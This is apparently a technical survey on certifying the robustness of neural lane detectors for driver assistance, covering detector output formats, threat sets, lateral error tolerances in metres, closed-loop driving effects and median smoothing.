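# Certifying lane detectors that output curves, row positions or keypoints

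## Lane detector outputs and what a certificate promises

Lane detection means finding the painted lines of a road in the image from a car's front camera. Driver-assistance systems use the result to keep the car centred in its lane and to warn a driver who drifts out of it. Most lane detectors are now neural networks. A network takes in one image and returns a description of where each line runs.

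Someone who tampers with the camera image, or lays a printed patch on the road, can also make a detector report a line to the left or right of the real one. One response is to prove in advance how far the reported line can move under a given kind of tampering. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It has to concern the numbers the detector returns, and detectors differ a good deal in what they return.

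### What a detector returns for one image

The most direct design labels every pixel. He, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning*, that such a network returns masks the same size as the image, marking which pixels belong to which lane line. An image from TuSimple, a highway benchmark, measures 1280 by 720 pixels and so gets 921,600 labels. Planning software cannot use a mask directly, because it computes the centre line of the lane from lane lines given as ordered points or equations. Another program therefore picks the strongest response at evenly spaced heights in each mask and fits a curve through those points.

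The other designs return something close to the final line straight away. Qin, Wang and Li (2020), in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection*, fixed a set of image rows in advance, called row anchors, and had the network choose where each lane line crosses each row. On TuSimple there are 56 such rows, ten pixels apart, and each row has 100 cells, so a cell is 12.8 pixels wide. The network scores all 100 cells, plus one extra cell that stands for "no lane on this row". Leaving out the extra cell, it turns the scores into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ and computes the position as their weighted average:

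position = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 100·p₁₀₀

The averaging gives a position finer than one cell, but it also makes the position sensitive to small amounts of probability far from the line. If one per cent of the probability moves from cell 40 to cell 90, the average moves by half a cell, or 6.4 pixels. Qin and colleagues chose the design for speed. On CULane, a larger benchmark with city streets as well as highways, they put the ideal number of calculations for the final classification at about 17,000, against 1.15 million for labelling pixels.

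Row anchors work well for lines that run up the image and badly for flat ones. Qin, Zhang and Li's follow-up paper, *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (2022), shows that localisation error grows by a factor of 1/sin θ when a line meets the row at angle θ, so it doubles at 30 degrees. Their second version keeps row anchors for the two lines beside the car and uses fixed image columns for the lines further out. It also moves the prediction of whether a line exists at an anchor into a separate output.

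A detector that uses line anchors starts with a set of straight lines across the image. For each one, the network predicts a sideways offset at evenly spaced heights, the number of heights at which the lane line is present, and a confidence score. LaneATT, which Tabelini (2021) introduced in *Keep Your Eyes on the Lane*, also has a mechanism that gathers information from the whole image. CLRNet, from 2022, starts with fewer lines and adjusts them in several passes. Both produce far more candidates than there are lines on the road, so a filter discards those with low scores and those that nearly duplicate a better one. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, a detector built on CLRNet, found that the score in existing detectors of this type has a correlation of only 0.40 with how well a candidate fits the real line, so the filter sometimes keeps the worse of two. Their own score reaches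 0.69. Any proof about such a detector has to account for the filter, because a tampered image can leave every candidate in place and still change which one survives.

Curve detectors go furthest in reducing a line to a few numbers. PolyLaneNet, which Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues presented in *PolyLaneNet* (2020), describes each line by a cubic polynomial that gives the horizontal position x at image height y:

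x = a₃y³ + a₂y² + a₁y + a₀

For each line, the network returns the four coefficients, a vertical offset that limits the line's extent, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It returns one horizon height for the whole image. The detector ignores lines with a confidence below 0.5.

Coefficients are awkward to learn, since none of them corresponds to a place in the image. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling*, replaced them with the four control points P₀ to P₃ of a cubic Bézier curve:

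B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3t(1−t)²P₁ + 3t²(1−t)P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1

BézierLaneNet returns eight numbers per line, two for each of four control points, and a score for whether the line exists. On CULane it does this for 50 candidate lines at once. The curve always stays inside the smallest convex shape containing its four control points, so errors in the points are easier to translate into errors in the line than errors in polynomial coefficients are.

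Keypoint detectors find individual points on the lines, and many then have to work out which points belong to the same line. GANet (2022) predicts the displacement from each keypoint to the start of its line and groups the points that lead to the same start. *PoseDriver* (Borhani, Mordan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the detection of human joints. It represents each lane line as a fixed number of evenly spaced points in a fixed order, with the connections between neighbours built into the output.

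Most of these designs date from 2020 to 2022, but researchers still use all of the forms. GFSR and PoseDriver are new detectors of the line-anchor and keypoint kinds. In January 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested one training method on six detectors for low-power hardware, including mask, anchor and curve designs (*Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization*). A known weakness of curves is that a slight error in a parameter can grow along the line until the far end is well off, as Wang and colleagues point out in the GFSR paper. They were describing ordinary prediction errors, but the same applies to errors that an attacker causes.

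### What driver-assistance products use

It is hard to find out which of these forms ordinary cars use, because carmakers keep their lane-keeping software closed. For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) collected 389 hours of driving from 62 production models and had to reverse-engineer part of the cars' internal data traffic. For some makes, they could read whether the car had detected a line and how far the car was from the lane centre, but neither signal shows whether the network produced a mask or a curve. An older version of NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a vehicle developers' software kit, lists segmentation, regression and end-to-end versions of its lane-marking networks, so at least one supplier has offered both networks that label pixels and networks that output numbers directly.

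The documented case is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that runs on a small camera device owners fit to the windscreen. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) reports that its single network, Supercombo, predicted the car's future path and other features of the road. A third-party reading of the code, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), describes the old output as one list of 11,337 numbers containing the path, the left and right lane lines, the road edges and a standard deviation for each output. The network therefore produced lane lines directly as numbers, without an intermediate mask.

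Openpilot no longer steers by those lines. According to Comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, from version 0.9.6 the model directly predicted a desired curvature, or how sharply the car should turn. In *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, one network still predicts lane lines and road edges, but the software only draws them on the screen. A second, smaller network chooses the actions. A certificate for openpilot's lane lines would therefore bound what the driver sees on the screen, but not the steering. Covering the steering would require certifying the curvature. Curvature is also a single number, so the methods for bounding one lane measurement apply in principle, but a tolerance stated for lane lines does not.

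### The three parts of a certificate

Let x be an image and f(x) one number that the detector returns for it, such as the horizontal position of the left lane line on image row 400. A certificate for that number needs a threat set, which is the set of altered images that the proof covers. It also needs an output claim, here that f(x′) lies within a given interval for every x′ in the threat set. If the proof relies on random sampling, the certificate also needs a confidence level.

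Suppose, as an invented example, that a certificate guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that the left line on row 400 stays between pixels 604 and 628 for every change of size 0.5 or less to a given image. The chance that an unlucky draw of samples produced a wrong interval is then at most one in a thousand. If the interval is right, it holds for every attack in the threat set, not just 99.9 per cent of them.

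Certificates for classifiers make a simpler claim about the output. In their slides on *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Vechev, Baader and Fischer state it as an output that stays the same for every change up to a given radius, with confidence 1 − α. This is too strict for a lane position, which will shift by some fraction of a pixel under almost any change to the image. A certificate for a lane detector instead gives an interval for the position, and should be judged by the width of that interval.

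*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) lists three ways to obtain the proof: networks built so that their output cannot change faster than their input, methods that carry bounds through the network layer by layer, and randomized smoothing. Smoothing runs the original network, called the base model, on many copies of the image with random noise added, and combines the results into one prediction. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed model, so it does not cover a car that runs the base model on the plain image.

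A certificate limits how far tampering can move a detected line from its position on the untouched image, which may already be wrong. Suppose a detector places the line 10 pixels too far left on the untouched image, and the certificate allows 12 pixels of movement either way. Tampering could then leave the line up to 22 pixels off without violating the certificate. Each certificate applies to only one image, so the next camera frame needs its own. A figure for a whole test set is a count of the images that received a useful certificate.

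Some certificates are true but useless. With row anchors, the reported position is an average over the cells of a row, so it always lies between the first cell and the last, however the image is changed. "The line stays within the image" is therefore a valid output claim for every threat set. A bound like this, too wide to exclude anything of interest, is called vacuous. Certification methods can return bounds that are nearly as wide, so readers learn very little from a certificate reported without its interval width.

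Most work on the robustness of lane detectors offers measurements rather than certificates. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) trained LaneATT, Ultra Fast Lane Detection, BézierLaneNet and GANet and tested them on simulated road damage, obstructions, shadows and reflections. GANet's average score fell from 88.08 to 80.55, the largest drop of the four, though it still had the highest score. Such tests show how detectors handle the conditions tested, but not how they would handle a shadow of another shape or one designed by an attacker. Experiments on defences have the same limit. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) adds a check on the detected lanes and calls it verification, but its evidence is experimental. An attacker who knows about a defence can search for an input that its designers never tried.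 A certificate makes that search pointless within the threat set, because the proof covers every image in it.

### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

A certificate guarantees nothing about perturbations outside its threat set, so the choice of set matters as much as the proof. Two threat sets cover most existing work and most perturbations a lane detector is likely to encounter.

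One kind consists of small changes spread over the image. Their size is usually measured as the Euclidean, or L2, distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in every colour value of every pixel, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The L2 radius of a certificate is the largest size it covers. For example, Ultra Fast Lane Detection shrinks its images to 288 by 800 pixels, which with three colours makes 691,200 values. A change of L2 size 1 spread evenly over them alters each value by about 0.0012, or a third of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is too small to see. A certificate with radius 1 does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, because that change has an L2 size of 1.73.

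The other set allows any change inside one patch of limited size and none outside it. The proof must hold for every position of the patch within the permitted area. This set is the better model of a sheet or stain on the road. Changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white has an L2 size of about 87, so a certificate with an L2 radius of 1 does not cover it. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed to be the first certificates against patches for networks that label pixels. Patch defences hide parts of the image, and their guarantees have no L2 radius.

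Neither set contains the other, so a lane detector certified for one can fail badly under the other. A certificate for either set also gives little assurance against rain, glare or a misaligned camera, which change most of the image by a large amount.

### Why certificates for masks do not carry over

Pixel-labelling networks already have certificates, but these count pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the label of each pixel and let the model abstain from labelling a pixel where the label is uncertain. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, bound the number of predictions that stay unchanged, using the fact that an attacker has only one image with which to disturb all the labels. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous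 Driving* (2021) describes an uncertified measure, the largest number of pixels that a change of limited size can turn from correct to incorrect.

A lane line can move a long way while very few pixels change label. A line eight pixels wide that runs through 500 rows of a TuSimple image covers 4,000 pixels. If the whole line moves 100 pixels to the left, those 4,000 pixels lose their label and 4,000 others gain it, so 8,000 of the image's 921,600 labels change, or 0.87 per cent. A certificate that 99 per cent of the pixels keep their labels permits this move. It also permits a move of 300 pixels, because the number of changed labels stops growing once the old and new lines no longer overlap.

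A pixel certificate can also limit where a line may be if it lists which pixels are stable, rather than only counting them. If every pixel on a row is certified as background except those in a band 20 pixels wide, the line can only be inside that band. This is a fair way to get from labels to a position for a mask detector, but the result will often be weak. Fischer and colleagues report that their model abstains where classes meet, and a painted line a few pixels wide consists almost entirely of such places. The program that fits a curve to the mask would also need its own analysis, particularly if it uses the strength of the responses rather than the final labels.

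A curve detector outputs no pixel labels to certify. Errors in a segmentation mask may be scattered, and a curve fit can absorb a few stray pixels, but one wrong coefficient from a curve detector can displace the entire line. If tampering adds a twentieth of the image width to the constant term a₀ of a PolyLaneNet line, for example, the line moves 64 pixels sideways on every row of a TuSimple image, yet remains smooth and plausible. The certificate therefore has to bound the line's displacement.

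Having so few outputs has one advantage. When a proof relies on sampling, each certified output adds a chance of error, and Fischer and colleagues had to correct for the very large number of pixels they certify together. The simplest correction divides the permitted error equally among the outputs. If the total is 0.001, each pixel of a TuSimple image is allowed about one in a billion, while each of the eight numbers of a Bézier curve is allowed 0.000125, which takes far fewer samples to reach.

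### The nearest precedent

There seems to be no published certificate for a lane detector that returns curves, row positions or keypoints. Limited searches up to December 2026 found none, but one may exist under another name or inside a company.

The closest work comes from General Motors. In *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*, Bond and Lingg (2022) proposed probabilistic local equivalence, a way to measure the robustness of networks that are not classifiers. It builds on randomized smoothing and applies to arbitrary functions, so in principle it would cover a network that returns lane coordinates. They tried it on two versions of a network that segments lane lines in TuSimple images, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds deliberately manipulated images to the normal ones.

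The adversarially trained network did slightly better than the other network on normal images, scoring 0.85 against 0.82 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true lanes, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was much larger on manipulated images, where its F-measure, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.49 against 0. Probabilistic local equivalence also distinguished the two networks, as Bond and Lingg had hoped.

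Their study shows that smoothing can be applied to a lane network and that the result reflects a real difference in robustness. However, the 0.49 is a measurement on particular manipulated images, and both scores measure how well lanes match, so they don't give the sideways error. Certifying a lane position with this idea would require fixing a threat set and proving an interval in pixels. One would also need to know how wide that interval can be before the car leaves its lane.

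## How much lane error a car can absorb

A certified interval 24 pixels wide, like the invented one in the previous section, may be harmless or may allow an error large enough to put the car in the next lane, depending on how far ahead the detector located the line, how wide the lane is and how long the error lasts. So the tolerance has to be based on how far the car can move sideways and how large a lane measurement error would move it that far.

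### The room beside the car

A car in the exact middle of its lane has the same gap on both sides:

room on each side = (lane width − car width) / 2

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which describes a printed road patch that pulls lane-centring systems off course, puts this gap at 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) says the highway figure is for a lane 3.6 m wide, which implies a car 2.13 m wide. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) arrives at 0.668 m for a simulated lane 3.5 m wide and a Tesla Model 3 that measures 2.164 m with its mirrors. This is 6.7 cm less than the highway figure. The narrower lane accounts for 5 cm of the difference and the wider car for the rest.

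Many roads leave less room than this. One sample drive in Wang and colleagues' OpenLKA recordings has a nominal lane width of 3.35 m, which would give the same Tesla 0.593 m on each side. Lorries are wider, so they have less room in the same lane. German road design allows a vehicle of the maximum width, 2.55 m, to move sideways by 0.70 m in towns, 0.95 m on rural roads and 1.20 m on motorways, according to *LSM*, a safety score for lane detectors proposed by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024). These figures appear to be totals for both sides, since 2.55 m plus 1.20 m makes a motorway lane of 3.75 m. A centred lorry would then have 0.60 m on each side on a motorway and 0.35 m in town.

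Not all of the gap is available for errors caused by tampering. Gamerdinger and colleagues count only 80 per cent of it as safe, which reduces 0.668 m to 0.534 m. Ordinary driving also uses some of it. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that production cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre on nearly straight roads with clear markings. On bends the cars drifted outwards, by about 0.3 m on a curve of 100 m radius according to the study's fitted line. The study classes a deviation above 0.65 m as a critical failure, a threshold very close to the gap in Ghalan and colleagues' simulation.

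Subtracting 0.2 m of ordinary wander from 0.668 m leaves 0.468 m. The 0.2 m already includes the effect of normal detection errors in good conditions, so there is no need to subtract them again. In rain or on worn markings, these errors are larger and less than 0.468 m remains.

### From pixels to metres on a flat road

A camera's focal length can be given in pixels, and this makes the conversion simple. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length. An error in pixels therefore corresponds to this error on the road:

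sideways error = pixel error × distance / focal length

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 1 cm at a distance of 10 m and 5 cm at 50 m, so the 24-pixel interval is 0.24 m wide at 10 m and 1.2 m wide at 50 m. The focal length and the pixel error have to be measured at the same image resolution. If a network shrinks an image from 1,280 to 800 pixels across, a focal length of 1,000 pixels becomes 625 pixels.

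For detectors with row anchors, the row gives the distance. On a flat road, a point Z metres ahead appears f·h/Z rows below the horizon, where h is the camera height. The table applies this formula to a camera 1.5 m above the road and lists the lane-centre error that would use up Ghalan and colleagues' 0.668 m.

| Distance ahead | Rows below the horizon | Width of one pixel on the road | Pixels in 0.668 m |
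|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 | 1 cm | 67 |
| 20 m | 75 | 2 cm | 33 |
| 50 m | 30 | 5 cm | 13 |

At 50 m the whole gap is about as wide as one of the 12.8-pixel cells that Ultra Fast Lane Detection uses on TuSimple images. The row anchors also become sparse at that distance. Two adjacent anchors, ten pixels apart in the image, could lie 50 m and 75 m ahead.

Benchmarks don't adjust their error tolerance for distance. The TuSimple benchmark counts a point on a lane line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position, which with this camera means 0.2 m at 10 m and 1 m at 50 m. Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified the 20-pixel limit, and that a car can stay centred with a larger error if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. A detector can also pass the test at 50 m with an error that would take the car out of its lane.

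The car steers by the lane centre, usually the midpoint between the left and right lines. If both detected lines are 0.3 m too far right, so is the centre. If only one is, the centre is off by 0.15 m, and equal errors in opposite directions cancel. Gamerdinger and colleagues measure the error of the centre line for this reason. A certificate can account for cancellation only if it bounds the errors of the two lines jointly. With separate bounds of 0.3 m and 0.2 m, the centre could be off by as much as half their sum, 0.25 m.

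### Slopes and a pitching camera

Converting image positions to road positions goes wrong when the software assumes a flat road but the road ahead rises or falls. *Gen-LaneNet* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which presents a detector that estimates lane lines in three dimensions, gives the size of the error. If a point on the road is z metres higher than the road under the car, the software multiplies its true distance and sideways position by h/(h − z), where h is the camera's height above the road.

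If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the road has risen by 0.3 m at a point 50 m ahead, the factor is 1.25, so the software places that point 62.5 m ahead. On a straight road with the car centred in its lane, both lines appear too far out by the same amount, so the midpoint doesn't move. In a bend, even without any tampering, the software places a lane centre that is truly 2 m to the right at that distance 2.5 m to the right.

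A downhill road is worse for a certificate because it makes the software underestimate the error. If the same point lies 0.3 m lower, the software calculates that it is 41.7 m away and that each pixel covers 4.2 cm, when it really covers 5 cm. A certified error of 10 pixels would then appear as 0.42 m instead of 0.50 m.

Pitch, the nodding of the car and its camera, moves the horizon in the image. *TerrainForge* (2026) compared predictions of a car's pitch with measurements on 96 stretches of road, some hilly and some flat. Predictions that assumed a flat road were wrong by 0.45 degrees on average. This is only a guide to the likely error in converting image rows to distances, because it concerns the car's angle to the horizontal, while the conversion depends on its angle to the road ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 0.45 degrees shifts the horizon by about eight rows.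 A row that should correspond to 50 m could then be read as anything from 40 to 68 m. At 10 m, the same pitch error changes the distance by only 5 or 6 per cent.

*3D-LaneNet* (Garnett, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) measured how much error the flat-road assumption adds on real roads. Its network estimated the lane lines in three dimensions, with 68 per cent of points less than 7.5 cm from the true line up to 30 m ahead and less than 12.4 cm between 30 and 80 m. Assuming a flat road raised these distances to 19.1 cm and 64.1 cm. The 64.1 cm is nearly as large as the whole gap beside the car, although it includes errors in height as well as sideways errors. The test images came from a single drive, and hillier or flatter country would give different numbers.

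A certificate in metres therefore has to state which slopes and pitch angles it covers and use the worst-case conversion among them. Reading the lines close to the car keeps this margin small, but at highway speed the controller needs lane positions from further ahead.

### Errors in a curve and how long they last

Some software describes the lane as a curve on the road surface, with the sideways position at distance L given by

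offset = c₀ + c₁L + c₂L²/2

Here c₀ is the offset beside the car, c₁ is the direction of the lane relative to the car in radians, and c₂ is its curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The coefficients of PolyLaneNet and the control points of BézierLaneNet describe curves in the image, so they need the conversion from pixels first. If each of the three road coefficients has its own error bound, the offset error is at most the sum of the three contributions. Errors of 0.05 m in c₀, 0.005 in c₁ and 0.0002 per metre in c₂ give an offset error of up to 0.11 m at a distance of 10 m and up to 0.55 m at 50 m.

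A single number for the whole line can hide this growth. *EPSM* (2025), which adapts Gamerdinger and colleagues' score, averages the sideways deviation along the line before comparing it with the tolerance. Over the first 50 m of this example, the average is 0.26 m, which is more than twice the error at 10 m and less than half the error at 50 m. A tolerance should instead be stated for the look-ahead distance, where the controller reads the line.

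An error in curvature also builds up as the car drives. Suppose the car follows a lane whose reported curvature is wrong by a constant amount Δκ. At speed v its heading error after t seconds is Δκ·v·t. Multiplying by v gives the speed at which the car moves sideways, and adding that up over a time T gives

sideways drift = ½ × Δκ × (vT)²

Setting the drift equal to the room beside the car gives the largest curvature error the car can absorb:

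curvature tolerance = 2 × room / (vT)²

With 0.668 m of room and an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, the car can tolerate a curvature error of about 0.0049 per metre at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), but only 0.00043 per metre at 30 m/s (67 mph). At the higher speed, a detector that reports a gentle bend of 2,300 m radius on a straight highway can steer the car onto the line in under two seconds. The sideways acceleration needed is the same at any speed, 0.39 m/s², or about 4 per cent of gravity, so a driver may feel little before the wheels reach the line.

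Ghalan and colleagues derive the same relation for a network that outputs a steering angle. For small angles, the curvature of a car's path is the steering angle divided by the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. They express steering as a fraction of the largest permitted angle, so their formula is

steering tolerance = 2 × wheelbase × room / ((vT)² × largest steering angle)

Their car has a wheelbase of 3.005 m and a steering limit of 70 degrees. At 8.94 m/s, the tolerance is 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of that limit. They use this figure to judge formal proofs about small steering networks. The curvature version of the tolerance suits openpilot, which steers by a predicted curvature.

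The time T matters more than the exact lane width because the tolerance depends on the square of T. Ghalan and colleagues fitted their value of 1.85 seconds to the steering errors at which their simulated car began to leave a highway lane, rather than taking it from human reaction times, and then reused it on a second road. Their highway verdicts stayed the same over a range of values that included 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time to a surprise. But the fitted value is specific to that car, controller and speed, so the 30 m/s figure above is an extrapolation.

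*Dirty Road Can Attack* starts from the driver's duty to watch the road and take over when the system fails. British guidance and the US National Safety Council allow drivers 3 seconds to react to a hazard, and the paper set a stricter limit of 2.5 seconds for the attack to succeed. The curvature tolerance under both sets of assumptions, and with ordinary wander subtracted, is as follows.

| Room and duration of the error | At 8.94 m/s | At 30 m/s |
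|---|---|---|
| 0.668 m, 1.85 s | 0.0049 per metre | 0.00043 per metre |
| 0.468 m (0.2 m of wander subtracted), 1.85 s | 0.0034 per metre | 0.00030 per metre |
| 0.735 m, 2.5 s | 0.0029 per metre | 0.00026 per metre |

Even 2.5 seconds may be optimistic for a driver who relies on the dashboard. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production car models and estimates that the lane display reported "not detected" in only 47 per cent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When the driver was not in control and the display showed a detected lane but a separate vision system had low confidence, the car's sideways position varied about 60 per cent more over the next three seconds than when the display and the vision system agreed.

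The formula also leaves out the angle between a drifting car and its lane. At 8.94 m/s, the car has turned by about 4.6 degrees after 1.85 seconds. A front corner 2.3 m ahead of the point where the offset is measured is then about 19 cm further out than that point, so it crosses the line earlier. At 30 m/s the angle is smaller, and the difference is about 5 cm.

### Four detectors on a patched road

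The formulas give the largest error a car can tolerate, but not the error a real attack produces. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) has the fullest measurements of the latter. Sato and Chen tested one detector of each of four types, all trained on TuSimple images: SCNN (which labels pixels), Ultra Fast Lane Detection, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT.

The test drives were 100 one-second clips of real driving at more than 30 mph, with the lane lines marked by hand in all 2,000 frames. Sato and Chen connected each detector to openpilot's steering controller and a simple model of a Toyota RAV4. When the simulated car left the recorded path, they warped the recorded images to show the road from the car's new position. For the attacks, they placed a patch 3.6 m wide and 36 m long on the road, 7 m ahead of the car. They designed the patch separately for each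 detector, to push the car left in 50 clips and right in the other 50.

Their main measure, end-to-end lateral deviation, is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during that second. Computing it requires simulating the whole drive, so they also devised a measure that needs less computation, called per-frame simulated lateral deviation. The simulated car steers by the detector's output for one frame, then by the true lane centre for several more. The measure is the car's largest deviation divided by the number of frames.

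The table gives the average end-to-end deviation and the TuSimple accuracy, the share of points within 20 pixels. Its last two columns show the correlation between accuracy and deviation for each detector.

| Detector | Deviation without / with patch | Accuracy without / with patch | Correlation without patch | Correlation with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 m / 0.48 m | 93% / 68% | −0.65 | −0.13 |
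| Ultra Fast | 0.18 m / 0.58 m | 92% / 60% | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 m / 0.38 m | 78% / 59% | −0.60 | −0.27 |
| LaneATT | 0.21 m / 0.72 m | 89% / 51% | −0.57 | 0.08 |

Without a patch, the four detectors drove about equally well, although PolyLaneNet's accuracy was far lower than the others'. With the patch, LaneATT's average deviation came within 2 cm of the 0.735 m gap after one second. PolyLaneNet deviated least, by 0.38 m, although its accuracy under attack was the second lowest. Gamerdinger and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a deviation in metres whether a car is safe without also knowing the vehicle and the road. On the local road in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, where the gap is 0.285 m, all four average deviations under attack would put the car over the line.

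A smaller deviation from the lane centre is better, so a negative correlation between accuracy and deviation means that a detector tended to stay closer to the centre in clips where its accuracy was higher. Sato and Chen instead interpret the negative correlations as a warning that better benchmark scores may have made driving worse. The benchmark was a fair guide to each detector's driving on clean roads, but accuracy is little help in predicting where the car will go under attack, where the correlations are weak and those for SCNN and LaneATT are not statistically significant.

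Measuring the error in metres instead of pixels helped less than one might expect. Sato and Chen tried the average distance between the detected and true lines, seen from above. Its correlation with the car's deviation was 0.41 on clean roads and 0.29 under attack. They suggest that distant points dominate the average because they have the largest errors, even though they have little influence on the steering.

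The per-frame simulation did much better under attack, with correlations of at least 0.93, than on clean roads, where they ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. For the attacks, it used frames from a drive in which the car was already moving off course, which probably explains some of the close match. The results still support translating a detector's error into its effect on steering before comparing it with a tolerance.

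PolyLaneNet's lead is less certain than the table suggests. When Sato and Chen gave all four detectors extra training on similar driving clips, its deviation under attack rose to 0.54 m, slightly more than SCNN's 0.52 m. This result doesn't support a general claim that curve detectors resist patches better than other types.

One second is also a short time. In 2021, Sato and Chen ran the simulation for 2.5 seconds, with a wider patch and 40 attack scenarios. The attack moved the car more than 0.735 m sideways in 98 per cent of scenarios for SCNN and LaneATT, 90 per cent for Ultra Fast and 78 per cent for PolyLaneNet. Even without a patch, the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path in 5 to 30 per cent of cases, partly because of inaccuracies in the simulation and partly because the drivers did not always keep to the centre of the lane.

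### Why a bound for one frame does not bound the path

Even if a certificate proves that tampering can move the detected lane centre by at most 0.3 m in one camera frame, the car may not stay within 0.3 m of its path. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes lane keeping as a loop. The camera takes an image, the network estimates the car's position, the controller sets the steering, and the car moves to a new position, where the camera takes the next image. An error in one frame therefore changes the images the camera takes afterwards.

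Each of those later images needs its own certificate, and 2.5 seconds of driving at 20 frames per second produces 50 images. Certifying all 50 images from a recorded drive is not enough, because the attacked car would leave the recorded path and its camera would capture different images.

Errors can also add up. An attacker who can shift the reported curvature slightly in every frame will shift it in the same direction each time, and the car's drift grows with the square of the time. By contrast, if the reported lane centre is off by a constant 0.3 m and the controller is stable, the car settles about 0.3 m off centre, though it may overshoot first.

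A large error in a single frame need not make the car leave its lane. At 30 m/s, a curvature error ten times the tolerance moves the car sideways by only about half a centimetre during a 0.05-second frame. It also leaves the car at a slight angle, drifting sideways at about 0.2 m/s, which the controller can correct if the next frames are right. Gamerdinger and colleagues ignore an error in the lane centre unless it persists over the distance the car covers during its processing delay. Ghalan and colleagues at first judged their steering networks by the worst frame, but found that this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

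They switched to the average steering error over the whole lap. This also has a weakness, because a strong two-second pull to the left can have little effect on the average over a long lap, or be cancelled out by a pull to the right elsewhere. An average over a moving window of length T would fit their formula better, since the formula assumes the error lasts for time T.

Evidence from other driving systems also suggests that position errors in recorded frames predict driving performance poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared networks that plan the car's path directly. The rank correlation between the simulated driving score and the distance from planned to recorded paths was −0.36, which was not statistically significant. The comparison covered only a handful of systems, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

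To bound the car's path, the error bound must also hold at every position the car could reach under attack, and the controller must not magnify errors too much. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves that if the training errors are bounded and the control loop meets an extra robustness condition, the perception errors stay bounded and the car remains in a region around its training data. As an invented example, suppose the car's sideways deviation is at most 1.5 times the lane-centre error. Keeping the car within 0.468 m then requires a bound of 0.31 m on the lane-centre error in every frame, which is about 16 pixels at 20 m with the camera described earlier.

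Hsieh and colleagues work backwards from the same requirement to calculate which position estimates would keep the car in its lane. They prove that this set is safe, but only measure how often a real network's estimates fall within it. In some simulated conditions, more than 90 per cent did. A certificate for the network's output could replace part of that measurement if the certified interval lies inside the safe set.

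## Bounding one lane measurement with median smoothing

In the last example, the lane centre could be off by at most about 16 pixels at 20 m. That holds if neither lane line moves by more than 16 pixels on the image row for that distance, so the basic task is to bound a single number, the horizontal position of one line on one row.

Median smoothing can bound the output of any network that returns a number. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to bound the corners of the boxes that an object detector draws. The method only needs to run the network and doesn't require access to its internals. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) later used medians in the same way for image-quality scores, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) did so for hidden watermarks.

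### Percentiles over noisy copies

Let f(x) be the position, in pixels, that the base model predicts for the left line on row 400 of image x. Median smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value of the image, runs the base model and records the predicted position. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a distribution of positions. The p-th percentile is the position with p% of the predictions at or below it. Median smoothing uses the 50th percentile as the lane position and two other percentiles as its bounds.

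The definition needs some care when a detector can return only certain values, such as whole cell numbers, because no position may then have exactly a share p of the answers at or below it. Chiang and colleagues therefore define two versions:

upper percentile = the smallest y with P(f(x + noise) ≤ y) ≥ p

lower percentile = the least upper bound of all y with P(f(x + noise) ≤ y) ≤ p

The lower and upper versions normally agree for positions that vary continuously. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Detection as Regression* (2020) pointed out that the submitted paper defined the lower version with a maximum, and that this maximum doesn't exist for a network that always returns the same number. The published definition avoids the problem.

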